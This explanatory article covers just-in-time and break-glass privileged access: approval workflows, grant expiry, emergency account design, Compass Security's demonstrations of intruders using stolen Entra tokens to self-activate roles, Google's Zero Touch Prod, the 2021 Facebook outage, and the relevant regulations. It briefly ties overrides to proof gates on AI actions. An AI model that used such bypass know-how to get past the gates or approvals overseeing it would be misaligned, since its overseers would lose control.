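# Break-glass and just-in-time privileged access: how emergency overrides work, how they are misused, and what they mean for proof-gated AI

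## What are just-in-time and break-glass access, and why do secure systems need them?

Access control is the part of computer security that determines who may read, change or run what. An organisation writes the rules, and software applies them each time somebody tries to open a file or restart a server. Much of the vocabulary goes back to Saltzer and Schroeder's *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975). The paper defines *authorize* as granting a principal access to certain information, and *revoke* as taking that access away. A principal is whatever holds the authorisation, whether or not it is a person. Many of the rules in the Australian Signals Directorate's *Guidelines for system access* (2026), part of the Australian government's security manual, cover programs and AI agents as well as staff.

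Privileged access lets a person or program change, read or shut down systems well beyond what an ordinary user can do, so an account that has it can do much more damage than most. The Australian Signals Directorate counts an account as privileged if it can alter or get round security controls, even when its powers are otherwise small. *Privileged Access Management* (2025), from New Zealand's signals intelligence agency, the GCSB, gives everyday examples such as installing or removing software, deleting data and changing how a system is configured. It adds that an organisation may have two or three times as many privileged accounts as employees, including some that nobody has recorded.

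The standard answer to this danger is least privilege, the rule that every person and program should have only the rights its work requires. Saltzer (1973), in *The "Principle of Least Privilege" and Multics*, credited the idea to David J. Edwards of the US National Security Agency. Saltzer studied programs in one operating system, Multics, and reported finding no case where the principle seriously conflicted with the system's purpose. Applying the principle to people soon produces such conflicts, as the example below shows.

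Least privilege also applies to how long someone holds access. If an administrator needs powerful rights for ten minutes a week but holds them all week, the rights sit unused for the other 10,070 minutes, when anyone who steals the password could still use them. Privileged access that someone holds all the time, whether or not they use it, is called standing privilege. Google Cloud's *Privileged Access Manager API* describes a product built to move customers from "always-on standing privileges" to access that people request when they need it.

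### A database fails at 3 a.m.

Suppose a bank's payments database fails at 3 a.m. and card payments stop. The engineer on call can see what has gone wrong, and to fix it she needs to change one setting and restart the database. Because the bank follows least privilege, her account lets her monitor the database but not change or restart it. She asks for more access, but the manager who approves such requests is asleep and does not answer.

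An access system that fails closed refuses an action whenever the system that should approve it is unavailable or has not returned a decision. If the bank's system works this way, she can do nothing until somebody wakes up. Real products do this too. For example, according to Google Cloud's *Privileged Access Manager overview*, a request that needs approval expires if nobody approves or denies it within 24 hours.

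*Enforcing Well-formed and Partially-formed Transactions for Unix* (Povey, 1999) gives a more ordinary example. An employee with a deadline comes in early, finds that someone has changed the printer's configuration, and cannot find the system administrator. Normally nobody would want that employee to edit the configuration file, but refusing access that morning means a missed deadline. Povey argued that security systems exist to reduce the risks of granting access and rarely account for the risks of refusing it.

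The bank can therefore err by granting access it should refuse or by refusing access somebody needs. Too much access invites breaches. *Dynamic, Flexible, and Optimistic Access Control* (Peisert and Bishop, 2010) likens refusing needed access to a denial of service, an attack that makes a system unusable, except that here the victims are the organisation's own staff.

### Why a better rule does not settle it

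The bank could have written a rule giving the on-call engineer repair rights whenever the database is down, which would have covered this particular night.

But consider a thief who has stolen the engineer's login and crashed the database on purpose. The account is right, the hour is right and the database really is down. A rule gives the same answer whenever it has the same inputs, so this one must either let the thief in or keep the engineer out. The bank can add inputs, such as a physical security key or an incident number, and each will separate some honest requests from some dishonest ones. It will not separate all of them, because part of what makes a request legitimate is what the person means to do with the access, and the software has no measurement of that. (A rule can always avoid *one* of the errors. Refusing everybody never admits a thief.)

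The other difficulty is that administrators can't foresee every need. Povey noted that they can set up special entry points for unusual tasks, but only if they know about the need in advance, and nobody would have thought to set one up for the printer file. Hospitals face this problem constantly. Ferreira, Cruz-Correia and colleagues designed an access policy for a Porto university hospital where more than 500 doctors used the records system every day. Their paper, *How to break access control in a controlled manner* (2006), observes that traditional models assume the permissions are known beforehand, but that nobody can predict every case in practice. Drawing on audit data, interviews and observation, *Access Control in Healthcare Information Systems* (2009), a Norwegian doctoral thesis, takes the similar view that care is often too unpredictable for strict rules and that clinicians therefore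 need some way to bypass them.

Whether the bank should grant a request like the engineer's depends on the chance *p* that the request is illegitimate, the harm *H* from granting an illegitimate one, and the damage *D* from refusing an honest one. The expected harm is *pH* if the bank grants the request and (1 − *p*)*D* if it refuses, though the bank has at best a rough idea of *p*. If one such request in a thousand comes from a thief, granting does less harm on average unless the thief could do more than 999 times the damage of a night without payments. A thief could not do that much damage with a shared printer, but might with an account that can alter payments and destroy the backups.

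An organisation can reduce *H* by limiting how long elevated rights last and by setting off an alarm the moment somebody uses them. Rights that last two hours instead of forever give a thief less time to use them, and an alarm may let another person step in sooner. Just-in-time and break-glass access build on these measures.

### Two mechanisms

Just-in-time access is privileged access that a system grants on request, for a stated task, and removes automatically after a set time. In Google Cloud's version, an administrator decides beforehand who may request access, which rights they may request, how long access can last, and whether they must give a reason or get approval. The UK's Cabinet Office tells its staff to limit sessions to 12 hours. Australia's manual lists just-in-time administration as a separate control, while New Zealand's says only that agencies should consider time limits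 on privileged accounts.

Just-in-time access works well for planned work. If the bank's engineer has maintenance to do on Tuesday evening, she requests access that afternoon, a colleague approves it, and her rights expire by midnight. The bank can always require prior approval for such work, meaning permission from a person or an automatic rule before the action happens.

Just-in-time access doesn't help her at 3 a.m., and arguably makes her position worse, since with standing privilege she could have repaired the database at once. Microsoft describes the extreme case in its guidance for Entra ID, the service that manages logins for many organisations. Every top administrator can *request* the role but nobody currently holds it, each request needs approval, and no approvers are listed. Approval then falls by default to administrators who currently hold the role. Since there are none, nobody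 can approve a request and the organisation is locked out.

Break-glass access is meant for nights like that. It lets someone skip the usual approval or restriction in an emergency, and the organisation relies on logs, alarms and later review instead. The name comes from the glass over a fire alarm, which anyone can break, but not without being noticed. In IT, it is usually a sealed account. At the bank, the engineer would take a security key from a safe, log in to an emergency account with full rights, and fix the database while an alert went out to the security team. Microsoft advises an alert on every sign-in to such an account and a review after every use to establish whether it was a drill, a real emergency or misuse.

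| | Who approves | When | For how long | What somebody checks afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standing privilege | A manager or system owner | Once, when the person first gets the rights | Until somebody removes them | From time to time, whether the person still needs the rights |
| Just-in-time access | A colleague or an automatic rule, if the organisation requires approval | At each request, before access begins | Minutes or hours, up to a fixed limit | Who had which rights, when, and for what stated reason |
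| Break-glass access | Usually nobody at the moment of use | The organisation chooses the permitted users in advance and judges each use later | Until the emergency is over and the custodian has changed the credentials | Whether the emergency was real, and what the person did |

Real systems don't always fit these rows. Google Cloud's just-in-time product can give selected emergency responders access without waiting for approval, which makes it a break-glass path with a time limit. Microsoft's emergency accounts, whose credentials are kept in a fireproof safe, hold the top administrator role permanently, which is standing privilege. The role is permanent because if it had to be requested during an emergency, the account could fail at the same moment as everything else. The two mechanisms therefore differ in whether they require prior approval, rather than in how long access lasts.

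The official texts do not quite agree even on approval. GCSB says that access to emergency accounts normally requires a manager's permission, which doesn't help if the manager is asleep. The Australian Signals Directorate says an organisation should always have some way to get in during an emergency, but it limits break-glass accounts to occasions when normal authentication (verifying who somebody is) cannot be used. Read literally, that excludes the engineer, because her login works and she lacks only permission. Microsoft's wording is wider and covers people who cannot sign in or cannot activate a role. A bank that wants its break-glass path to cover an approver who doesn't respond would do well to write that down in advance.

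### Preventing and detecting

Security people call a measure preventive if it stops an action from happening and detective if it reveals the action during or after the event. A lock is preventive and a camera is detective. Organisations generally want both. NIST's *Privileged Account Management for the Financial Services Sector* named the two aims together, preventing unauthorised access and rapidly detecting unapproved use of privileged accounts. (That guide never became a finished standard. Waltermire, Conroy and colleagues (2018) published it as a draft, and NIST, the US standards institute, stopped work on it in 2022.)

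Just-in-time access with an approver is mainly preventive. Break-glass access gives up the main preventive control and relies on detective ones, which are weaker than they first look because they work only if the system records what happened and somebody reviews the record. The Australian Signals Directorate warns that actions taken through a break-glass account will not be directly attributable to an individual, because the account is not assigned to one person, and that the system may not generate event logs at all. To help remedy this, it says the organisation must document who used the account, why, and what they did. GCSB notes that somebody with an unregistered privileged account could also use it to erase the logs.

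Detection also does not undo damage. If the engineer changes the wrong setting, a colleague can change it back in the morning, but if a thief has sent money abroad, even a perfect log of the transfer may not get it back. Povey, who gave a formal account of access granted first and checked later, therefore wanted administrators to be able to roll back or compensate for every such action. The same concern applies to a proof gate, which lets an AI system's action run only if a checker accepts a proof that it is safe. The gate is wholly preventive, so an override would leave only detection.

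Some measures fall between the two. Saltzer and Schroeder called them *prescripts*, a term that never caught on. A prescript is a rule that somebody must follow before getting access, meant to allow a moment for human judgment and make abuse less tempting. One example is a box where users must enter a reason, though anyone willing to type something can get past it.

### The hospital meaning

In hospitals, "break the glass" often means such a box. Ferreira and colleagues describe how it works in their Porto system. When a doctor searches for a patient whose record he has no permission to see, a message appears saying that he can open it anyway if he accepts that the system will log everything he does. The screen then freezes until he backs out or picks a reason. If he goes ahead, the system notifies his superior. The hospital had not fully introduced the policy when Ferreira and colleagues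 wrote, but they thought it was better than the older method, in which staff walked into the paper records room and read whatever was there.

Break-glass controls can also be used when there is no emergency. The American Medical Association's *Are “Break-the-Glass” functions required for employee EHR access?* describes hospitals that put a break-the-glass screen in front of the electronic health records (EHRs) of their own employees, to keep colleagues from looking without cause. Anyone outside the patient's care team must authenticate again and give a specific reason, and compliance staff monitor each access. The association objects to blanket use of the feature because it wastes clinicians' time.

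A clinician may see the break-glass warning screen during ordinary work, whereas a bank would expect to open its emergency account rarely, if ever, outside drills. Hospitals and IT departments are therefore counting different events when they report "break-glass use". However, the Joint NEMA/COCIR/JIRA Security and Privacy Committee's *Break-Glass* (2004), a white paper from medical equipment makers, used the term in the IT sense, for getting into a medical system when the normal login has failed.

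## How does a just-in-time grant work, from request to expiry?

The bank's engineer has maintenance to do on the payments database on Tuesday evening, and that afternoon she asks for two hours of administrator rights. She can ask only because somebody made her eligible beforehand. Eligibility only lets her request the rights, so she can't change or restart anything until the system grants them.

The later steps are similar across products, but the settings vary a lot. Three such products are Privileged Identity Management, the part of Microsoft's Entra ID that grants temporary rights; Google Cloud's Privileged Access Manager; and Teleport, a commercial product that controls access to servers and databases.

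### Asking for access

In Google's system, an administrator defines an *entitlement* beforehand, which can cover up to 30 roles (named bundles of permissions), according to Google Cloud's *Create entitlements in Privileged Access Manager*. Teleport users can't request anything until an administrator lists the roles they may ask for, according to Teleport's *Configure Access Requests*.

The engineer picks a role and a duration. Some Google Cloud customers can also limit a request to particular roles and resources. On Google Cloud, she can schedule the grant up to seven days ahead, according to *Request temporary elevated access with Privileged Access Manager*.

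Next she gives a reason, if the system requires one. Teleport doesn't by default. Microsoft can require a support ticket number, but *Configure Azure resource role settings in Privileged Identity Management* says the number isn't checked against a ticketing system. One of Teleport's sample configurations normally requires three approvals, but only one if the reason starts with "Ticket" and a number, which anyone can type.

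A reason is more useful if a person or program checks it against the facts. The *Teleport Approver Workflow* at GitLab, a software company that uses Teleport, requires the reason to link to a written issue explaining why the person needs access now and what they will do with it. The approver reads the issue before deciding. Google automates some of this checking. *Design for Least Privilege*, a chapter by Barrett, Joyner and other Google engineers, describes support staff attaching a case number when they open a customer's payment details, so that a program can check that the case belongs to that customer.

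The system may also ask the engineer to prove her identity again, in case somebody else is using her laptop. Microsoft's basic setting often skips this step. It requires multifactor authentication (a second proof of identity, such as a prompt on a phone), but a user who gave that proof earlier in the session may not see another prompt. An administrator can use a separate policy to force a new login at each activation. Even then, Microsoft allows ten minutes in which the user can activate more roles without another prompt.

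### Who decides, and for how long

| | Microsoft Entra | Google Cloud | Teleport |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval | Optional for each role | The administrator names approvers or lets access start without any | One approval, unless the administrator asks for more |
| When an unanswered request lapses | After 24 hours | After 24 hours, or at the scheduled start | After one hour, unless the requester sets another time |
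| Longest grant an administrator can allow | 24 hours | 7 days | 14 days, over several logins |

The limits in the last row differ widely. A fourteen-day grant still counts as just-in-time access, but for those two weeks it exposes the bank about as much as standing privilege does. GitLab's grants expire after 12 hours, and staff can renew them.

The companies also differ on who may approve requests. Microsoft's *Approve activation requests for group members and owners* rules out self-approval and approval by programs. Google Cloud lets customers appoint programs, including AI agents, as approvers and suggests having them validate tickets in place of slow manual checks. It can also require up to two rounds of approval, with up to five approvals in each.

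Organisations tend to match the approver to the risk. At GitLab, read-only access to test systems needs no approval, a manager can approve read-only access to live ones, and write access generally needs approval from an engineer on the teams that run the servers and databases. Emarsys, a marketing software company, varies the rule by time of day. Its *Privileged Access Management (PAM)* requires sign-off from a peer or manager during business hours and gives full access without approval during on-call hours. Under that policy, the bank's engineer could have repaired the database at 3 a.m., but a thief with her login would have had the same access.

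### From activation to expiry

Once somebody approves the request, the system grants the access. Microsoft adds the role to the engineer's account, or makes her a temporary member of a group that already has it. Google Cloud adds a rule with an end time to the resource's access policy. Teleport issues a certificate, a digital credential with an expiry time, and applies the shortest of the relevant time limits. If she asks for eight hours, has five left in her login session, and the role allows one, she gets one hour.

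The system's record of the grant does not include the commands she ran while it lasted. Barrett and colleagues are sceptical about recording commands as well, at least when the user has an open-ended command line, because a knowledgeable insider can easily get round many recording tools. Even a full transcript can be hard to read, because some programs redraw the whole screen and a reviewer has to replay the session.

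When the two hours end, Microsoft removes the role within seconds. The engineer can give it up early, but not in the first five minutes.

Removal sometimes fails. Microsoft's *Activate your group membership or ownership in Privileged Identity Management* describes a group with one permanent and one temporary owner. If the permanent owner leaves the company during the temporary owner's grant, Entra can't remove the temporary owner when the grant expires, because a group must keep at least one owner. The software retries for up to 30 days and then stops, and the temporary owner keeps ownership with no end date.

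### Counting the hours

Suppose the bank has twenty administrators. If they all have standing privilege, together they hold 20 × 168 = 3,360 privileged hours a week. If each one instead activates a role three times a week for two hours each time, the total falls to 20 × 3 × 2 = 120 hours, or 3.6% as many.

The number of administrators cancels out. With *k* activations a week of *d* hours each, the remaining share is *kd*/168, so doubling the length of each grant raises that share as much as doubling the number of grants. *Common Entra ID Security Assessment Findings* (2026), from the security-testing firm Compass Security, reports that many organisations allow activations of more than four hours and that users often leave the duration setting unchanged. Eight-hour grants would bring the bank to 480 hours, or 14%, and twelve-hour grants to 21%.

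The 3.6% is the chance that one particular administrator has active rights at a random moment. The chance that at least one of the twenty does is much higher, about 52% if they activate independently and at random times (1 − (1 − 6/168)²⁰ ≈ 0.52). Real administrators keep similar hours, so the true figure would probably be lower.

A more serious problem is that the sum only holds if an intruder cannot start a grant. In a demonstration by Compass Security, an intruder has stolen a login token, a piece of data that proves to other services that a user has signed in, from an administrator called Alice. The token records that Alice has already passed multifactor authentication. The intruder looks up which roles she is eligible for, requests the one that controls sign-in policies, types "CAP Change" as the reason, and gets the role for five hours. The intruder then switches off the policy that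 made every user pass multifactor authentication. An intruder who can do this chooses when the grant begins, so Alice's account is exposed for all 168 hours of the week.

In a second demonstration, the intruder can't pass the activation check, so they wait for Alice to do it. This time they have stolen a refresh token, which lets them get new login tokens for up to 90 days. When Alice activates her role and passes the check, the intruder gets a new token that includes her elevated rights and uses it to reset another user's password. If she activates her role three times a week, an intruder who waits a week can use all six hours of elevated access.

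Compass showed that these attacks can work, but not how often they happen. It recommends requiring a fresh login at activation, which would have stopped the second attack and made the first much harder. The first can still succeed within five minutes of a real login, because Microsoft doesn't require another login that soon.

Microsoft warns that access can also outlast the grant, because an application may cache the user's role. If that added an hour to every grant at the bank, the total would be 180 hours, or 5.4%.

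Changes made during the grant last even longer. The policy that the intruder switched off stays off after the five hours end. Compass lists assigning privileged roles to other people as a typical short task for a top administrator. An intruder with ten minutes of that access could give a second account permanent rights, which would remain after the first grant expired.

Approval by another person would make most of this harder, and Compass recommends it for the most powerful roles. It advises against approval for everyday roles because constant requests tire the approvers out. Some products automate approval to reduce the tedium. In Ping Identity's *Access requests*, an approver can tick a box to approve similar requests automatically from then on. If a thief then makes a similar request in the employee's place, it is approved too. Letting requesters approve themselves has much the same effect.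 Both arrangements leave a record, but nobody has checked the request.

A human approver may also be a weak check. Barrett and colleagues point out that an engineer may not feel able to refuse a manager, or somebody standing over their desk. They advise making sure people can say no before building an approval system.

So the 3.6% is a fair measure of what just-in-time access does against a thief who has Alice's password, can't pass the activation check and doesn't wait. It is a much weaker measure of what it does against a thief who has taken over her session.

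### Narrow operations

Shorter grants also do little to prevent honest mistakes, because administrators mostly make them while working, when they have their rights. Barrett and colleagues give temporary access some credit, because a command typed by accident does less damage if the person has fewer rights at that moment. But an engineer who restarts the live database instead of the test one will do it during an approved two-hour grant.

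The alternative is to let people perform specific operations instead of giving them broad rights. Barrett and colleagues compare ways of sending a new settings file to a group of web servers. Commonly, an automated program logs in to each server and makes the change, but that access also lets it shut the server down, replace its software, or read any data the server can read. A short script that accepts one settings file, checks it and restarts the web server lets the caller do only that.

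The bank could do the same for its database. An operation that changes one setting within fixed limits and then restarts the database would have been enough to resolve the 3 a.m. failure, and the engineer could have had permanent access to it. A thief with her login could use it to interrupt payments, but not to alter them or destroy the backups. In the earlier calculation, the operation lowers *H*, the harm from granting an illegitimate request, at every hour. It also makes approval more meaningful where the bank wants it, because an approver can see exactly what will happen.

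Google has tried this on a large scale under the name Zero Touch Prod ("prod" means production, the live systems that serve users). Every change to production must come from automation, pass a software check first, or go through an audited break-glass mechanism. Engineers send many commands to an intermediary called the Tool Proxy, which logs the command, checks that the engineer belongs to the right group, waits for a second person to approve it if it is sensitive, and then runs it. The servers refuse direct connections except in break-glass situations.

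A proxy can still allow a wide range of operations. In Google's published example, an administrator can run *any* command of one powerful tool once a lead approves, so the lead has to do most of the checking. Other parts of the project do more of the checking in software. *Zero Touch Prod* (Czapiński and Wolafka, 2019), a conference talk by two Google engineers, describes checks that stop an engineer from shutting down a service while it still has user traffic, and limits on how fast a change can spread.

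They also gave a simple model of why this matters more as a company grows. A team of 14 engineers looks after each service. If each engineer has a 0.1% chance of causing a major outage by mistake, the chance that a team has at least one is about 1.4%. With 100 services there are 1,400 engineers, and the chance of at least one major outage somewhere is 1 − 0.999¹⁴⁰⁰, or about 75%. Checks that caught half the mistakes would still leave a chance of about 50%. The model counts mistakes and does not include how long anyone holds access.

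Google estimates that Zero Touch Prod could have prevented or eased about 13% of the outages it evaluated. Staff set criteria for which outages counted, read a sample of the reports that engineers write after an outage, judged which outages the new rules would have helped with, and extrapolated to the rest. Czapiński and Wolafka apply the 13% to outages "in scope", so it may not hold for every outage at Google. It also relies on the company's own judgement of what would have happened, and it leaves out data thefts, which the project is also meant to prevent. Still, the two engineers say the savings were well above the cost of adopting the system.

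The approach has drawbacks. Someone must build and maintain each operation, and can't build one for a problem they haven't foreseen. Povey raised the same difficulty about special entry points. If the proxy fails, it also blocks everyone who depends on it, so Google runs several copies and keeps a break-glass route.

### Should emergency access be just-in-time too?

Some security engineers want to remove standing privilege altogether, a goal known as zero standing privilege. Nobody would hold privileged access except during a grant, even through an emergency account. *The Data Enclave Advantage* (Bistolfi, Georgescu and Hodson, 2025), a white paper from a company promoting just-in-time access to data, argues that an emergency account with permanent rights is an attractive target for theft all year, although the organisation may need it for only a few hours. It proposes accounts that can only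 request powerful access. Several people must approve each request, the rights expire automatically after a very short time, and every activation sets off an alert.

Their evidence is weaker than their argument. They say the attacker who breached Microsoft used "exactly this type of elevated access", but by their own description, the attacker got in through an old test account that had built up rights over the years. The breach is a good reason to remove forgotten privileges, but it is weak evidence about well-guarded emergency accounts.

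Requiring several approvers also makes it more likely that nobody gets in. Suppose each approver has a 50% chance of answering the phone at 3 a.m. If the bank names two approvers and requires both, the engineer gets access 25% of the time. If it requires any two out of five, she gets access 81% of the time. The bank could accept 81%, or add people to the pool until the odds were good enough.

A larger pool of approvers doesn't help if the approval system itself has broken. Barrett and colleagues give the example of a bad update that makes the authorisation system wrongly refuse people on a large scale, including the engineers who could fix it. Google's break-glass mechanism therefore bypasses authorisation completely. Barrett and colleagues would restrict it to the team responsible for keeping the service running, monitor every use closely and test it regularly. They would also restrict one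 version to particular rooms with extra physical security.

Czapiński and Wolafka describe a different fallback for each of three failures. If only the approval service is down, an engineer can ask to act alone, with a stated reason and probably an alert to the security team. If the proxy can't reach something it depends on, its operators can put it into an emergency mode, in which it might store its logs locally. If the proxy itself is down, the engineer asks for temporary membership of the groups that have direct access. This is also just-in-time access, and it works only if the system that manages the groups is still running.

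The proposal from Bistolfi and colleagues therefore suits emergencies in which the access system still works and the engineer only lacks rights, as on the night the payments database failed. It can't help when the access system itself fails, because someone then needs a credential that already works. Compass Security tells customers to forbid permanent privileged roles but makes an exception for emergency accounts.

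Two such accounts would add 336 privileged hours a week to the bank's 120, so nearly three-quarters of its privileged hours would come from sealed accounts it hopes never to use.

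## How is a break-glass path built, and what do the rules require?

The bank's two emergency accounts may sit unused for years, but they have to work on the first try for a tired engineer who has never used them. Until an emergency, nobody should be able to use them without the bank noticing. These aims sometimes conflict, and most of the design follows from them.

### The account and its credential

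Microsoft recommends at least two emergency accounts, so that one lost key or damaged account doesn't lock everybody out. It advises against tying them to a particular employee, who might be away or have left, although shared accounts make it harder to tell who acted. Microsoft also allows a separate emergency account for each administrator, which lets the bank tell who acted but increases the number of powerful accounts it has to guard.

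Many organisations automatically disable unused accounts, so the bank's routine clean-up could remove an emergency account before anyone needed it. Microsoft therefore says that the emergency account's credential must not expire or be removed for lack of use.

The credential then has to be stored. Microsoft suggests using safes in separate places, so that one fire doesn't destroy every key, and changing the combinations whenever someone with access leaves. A sealed envelope in a safe can be used without a working computer, but nobody will know it has been opened until someone checks the seal. A software vault can log each withdrawal as it happens, but it has to be running. Fordham University in New York uses a software vault, according to its *Emergency Access via Privileged Access Management Policy* (2023).

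The bank could also split the credential between two people so that neither can use it alone. As with requiring two approvers, the bank then has to reach both of them. Standard methods can instead divide the credential among three people so that any two can rebuild it. The bank then has to reach only two of the three, and a thief still has to steal from two people.

The bank also needs to write down what counts as an emergency. Microsoft's examples include a failed login provider, a mobile network breakdown that stops administrators from receiving their login codes, and a natural disaster. Fordham's policy requires both that the usual temporary access has failed and that somebody needs to act immediately. Without written conditions, the engineer has to guess whether she may open the safe, and whoever reviews her decision has nothing to judge it against.

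A hospital's override button needs fewer parts because the doctor has already logged in. There is no shared credential to guard, and the log records the doctor's name. But because the button depends on that login, it doesn't work when the login system is down.

### After somebody breaks the glass

In Microsoft's example, the alarm is a saved search that runs over the sign-in log at regular intervals and sends an email or text message if it finds a sign-in by a listed account. If the search runs hourly, an intruder may have most of an hour before anyone is alerted. Because the search looks for specific accounts, a sign-in by a third emergency account won't set off the alarm until someone adds that account to the list.

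The bank also needs a record of what the engineer did, ideally stored where the emergency account can't alter it. In an emergency, she usually needs an open-ended command line, which is hard to record reliably. Barrett and colleagues describe a worse alternative, which is to give her the underlying credentials directly, in a way that rules out any reasonable audit of their use.

When the emergency ends, someone has to revoke the engineer's access. If she read a password from an envelope, she still knows it, and she has unrecorded standing privilege unless the bank changes the password. Fordham requires staff to change the credentials immediately after use. Microsoft's *Plan and implement emergency access (breakglass) accounts* also recommends changing them every 90 days and whenever the relevant staff change. A physical security key is easier to take back, because its secret generally can't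 be copied. Even after she returns it, her laptop may hold a working login token, so the bank should also end her sessions.

After someone uses break-glass access, reviewers check what they did. Microsoft's process starts with preserving the logs, so that reviewers can compare the person's actions with what the emergency called for. Reviewers have to understand the commands and be willing to object to them, and Barrett and colleagues say these requirements can conflict. A teammate understands the work but may be a friend, and so reluctant to object. Google usually leaves break-glass reviews to the team concerned, which might go through the past week's uses at its regular meeting. Colleagues are well placed to notice someone repeatedly opening a resource they don't need. A central group looks for outside attackers, who may move between teams and leave only one or two odd events in each.

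Reviews can also improve the normal path. If engineers keep breaking the glass for the same task, somebody should build a safe operation for it.

Finally, the bank has to practise using its break-glass access. Microsoft advises a drill at least every 90 days, in which authorised staff sign in, perform an administrative task and check that the alarm goes off. Someone should warn the security team first. Organisations that skip drills may discover during a crisis that the credential has expired, the account is disabled or the alarm doesn't work. Google's *Emergency Response* describes an outage that lasted longer because the procedures for undoing a change were flawed, and nobody had tried them in a test environment.

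Break-glass exercises are as important for preparing staff as for testing equipment. Google's engineers warn that a technically sound break-glass mechanism can still fail if the people using it are stressed or don't know the tools. They suggest setting a maximum time between exercises, which a team leader can waive for anyone who regularly does equivalent work. They also try to make emergency access resemble ordinary access. For example, Google added an emergency mode to the browser extensions its staff already used for remote work.

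### Keeping the path independent

The central engineering rule is that a break-glass path must not depend on the system it is meant to rescue. If the bank's login service fails, an emergency account that signs in through that service is useless. The account is nearly as useless if the safe is behind a door whose badge reader relies on the login service, or if the instructions are on an internal website that requires a login. The bank has to check every step for such dependencies, including the alarm and the phone call to the person with the safe combination.

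Much of Microsoft's advice applies this rule. Emergency accounts should use a different authentication method from ordinary administrator accounts. Emergency access to cloud systems should not rely on the organisation's own servers, and emergency access to those servers should not rely on the cloud. If authentication needs a connected device, that device should have two routes to the network that can't fail for the same reason. Google's engineers add that responders need a way to talk when the usual chat service is down, and that telephone conference lines increasingly run over the internet.

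Making emergency access independent of ordinary systems often removes protections too. Microsoft tells customers to exempt emergency accounts from policies that block or restrict sign-in, such as a rule that only approved devices may connect. That rule might stop a thief as well as lock out an engineer during an emergency. Google's engineers accept that a fallback may need different protections but say its access policies must be equally strong. They also warn against special accounts that are exempt from revocation, since a thief who captured one could keep using it after the company had cancelled all other access.

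Letting a check *fail open*, meaning that the system allows access when the check is unavailable, avoids the problem, but attackers can exploit it. Google's engineers discuss a central database that lists which credentials are still valid. If servers accept any properly signed credential whenever they can't complete the check, an attacker can block the check and then use a credential that was revoked long ago. The engineers prefer to give each server its own copy of the list of revoked credentials, to use until it can get a newer one. The copy may be slightly out of date, but an attacker gains much less by cutting the connection.

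Short-lived credentials cause a related problem. They are good practice on ordinary days, but Google's engineers call them a "time bomb" if the outage outlasts them. Suppose the bank issues emergency credentials that last 24 hours and replaces them every 24 hours. If a six-hour outage starts at a random time and blocks replacements, there is a 6/24, or 25%, chance that the current credential expires before the outage ends. If the bank replaced them every 12 hours instead, the current credential would always have at least 12 hours left when an outage started. In general, the lifetime minus the interval between replacements has to be at least as long as the longest outage the bank wants to survive. A longer lifetime also gives a thief more time to use a stolen credential.

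Independence also conflicts with the advice to make emergency access feel familiar. Staff have less to remember when the emergency path shares more with the normal one, but the two are then more likely to fail together. They can probably share a browser and a set of habits, but not a login service.

### Facebook's outage of October 2021

On 4 October 2021, a command issued during routine maintenance took down the network connecting all of Facebook's data centres, according to the company's engineering account (Facebook, 2021). The command was supposed to assess the network's spare capacity. An automatic check should have stopped it, but the check had a bug.

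The failure then spread to Facebook's DNS servers, which translate names such as facebook.com into numerical addresses. They were designed to withdraw from the internet if they couldn't reach the data centres, since that normally meant a local fault. This time none of them could reach the data centres, so they all withdrew and nobody could find them, although they were still running.

Facebook's engineers couldn't reach the data centres in the normal way because the network was down, and the loss of DNS had broken many of their tools for investigating outages. Facebook's *out-of-band* access, a separate route for managing equipment when the main network fails, was also down, and the company did not explain why.

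So Facebook sent engineers to the data centres. These are hard to enter, and the equipment is designed to be difficult to modify even with physical access. The engineers needed extra time to activate the secure access procedures that let them in to work on the machines. The outage lasted about six hours, according to *How We Drained Every Backbone Router Simultaneously* (Richard, 2022), a talk by a Facebook engineer.

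Physical access finally worked because it didn't depend on the failed network. It was slow partly because Facebook had protected it well against intruders. The company still judged that better everyday security was worth a slower recovery from a rare event. That may well be right, but Facebook didn't say how much of the six hours were due to the protections, so outsiders can't check.

The restart went better. Power use at individual data centres had fallen by tens of megawatts, so switching everything on at once could have overloaded electrical systems. Facebook credited the smooth return to its long-standing drills, in which it deliberately took a service or a whole region offline. It had never practised losing the whole network between data centres. This is consistent with the argument for drills, but we can't tell from one outage how much a suitable drill would have helped.

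Google's engineers describe a less centralised approach. The company puts self-contained emergency services on equipment in many locations, so responders can start with whatever they can reach and work outwards.

### What the official rules require

The official rules are much less detailed than this engineering advice. In the United States, the HIPAA Security Rule protects electronic health information held by health-care providers, insurers and their contractors. Its *Technical safeguards* section, published online in the government's eCFR, requires "procedures for obtaining necessary electronic protected health information during an emergency". It doesn't define an emergency or specify who may declare one. A separate standard requires organisations to record and examine activity in their systems, but it sets no deadline and doesn't single out emergency access.

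This text is still current. The US health department proposed an extensive revision in January 2025, but McDermott's *Final action on HIPAA Security Rule modifications now projected for July 2027* (2026) reports that the department has reclassified it as a long-term action and moved the target date from May 2026 to July 2027. Davis Wright Tremaine's *HHS Updates HIPAA Rulemaking Timeframes* (2026) cautions that the new date is only a projection.

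NIST's *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations*, a catalogue now in its fifth revision, has two relevant entries. FedRAMP's *Access Control* lists the current release as 5.2.0, last modified in May 2026.

Control AC-2(2) requires systems to remove or disable emergency accounts automatically after a period the organisation chooses. STIGViewer's *Automated Temporary and Emergency Account Management*, which reproduces the control, lists it in NIST's standard sets for moderate- and high-impact systems. FedRAMP, the US government's programme for approving cloud services, sets the limit at 24 hours for its high level, according to The Art of Service's *Automated Temporary and Emergency Account Management*.

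NIST's automatic cut-off for emergency accounts doesn't conflict with Microsoft's advice that an emergency account must never expire, because NIST uses the term differently. Its emergency accounts are ones that an organisation activates quickly in a crisis, perhaps skipping the normal authorisation. According to STIGViewer's copy of the parent control, NIST separates these from "accounts of last resort", which remain available and have no automatic end date. The bank's sealed accounts are accounts of last resort, so the cut-off doesn't apply to them. An auditor who missed the distinction could make the bank disable accounts it needs.

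NIST's control AC-3(10) covers audited overrides. The organisation decides which roles may override access controls and under what conditions, and the system logs each use. NIST's examples of such conditions, reproduced in myctrl.tools' *Audited Override Of Access Control Mechanisms*, are a threat to human life and an event that threatens an organisation's critical work. The control is optional because none of NIST's standard sets includes it. It sets no deadline for review, and NIST covers review in a separate control.

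The European Union's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) covers banks and other financial firms. Its detailed requirements are in *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1774* (2024), which is in force. Regulation Tomorrow reports a May 2025 correction, which affected only the article on incident management.

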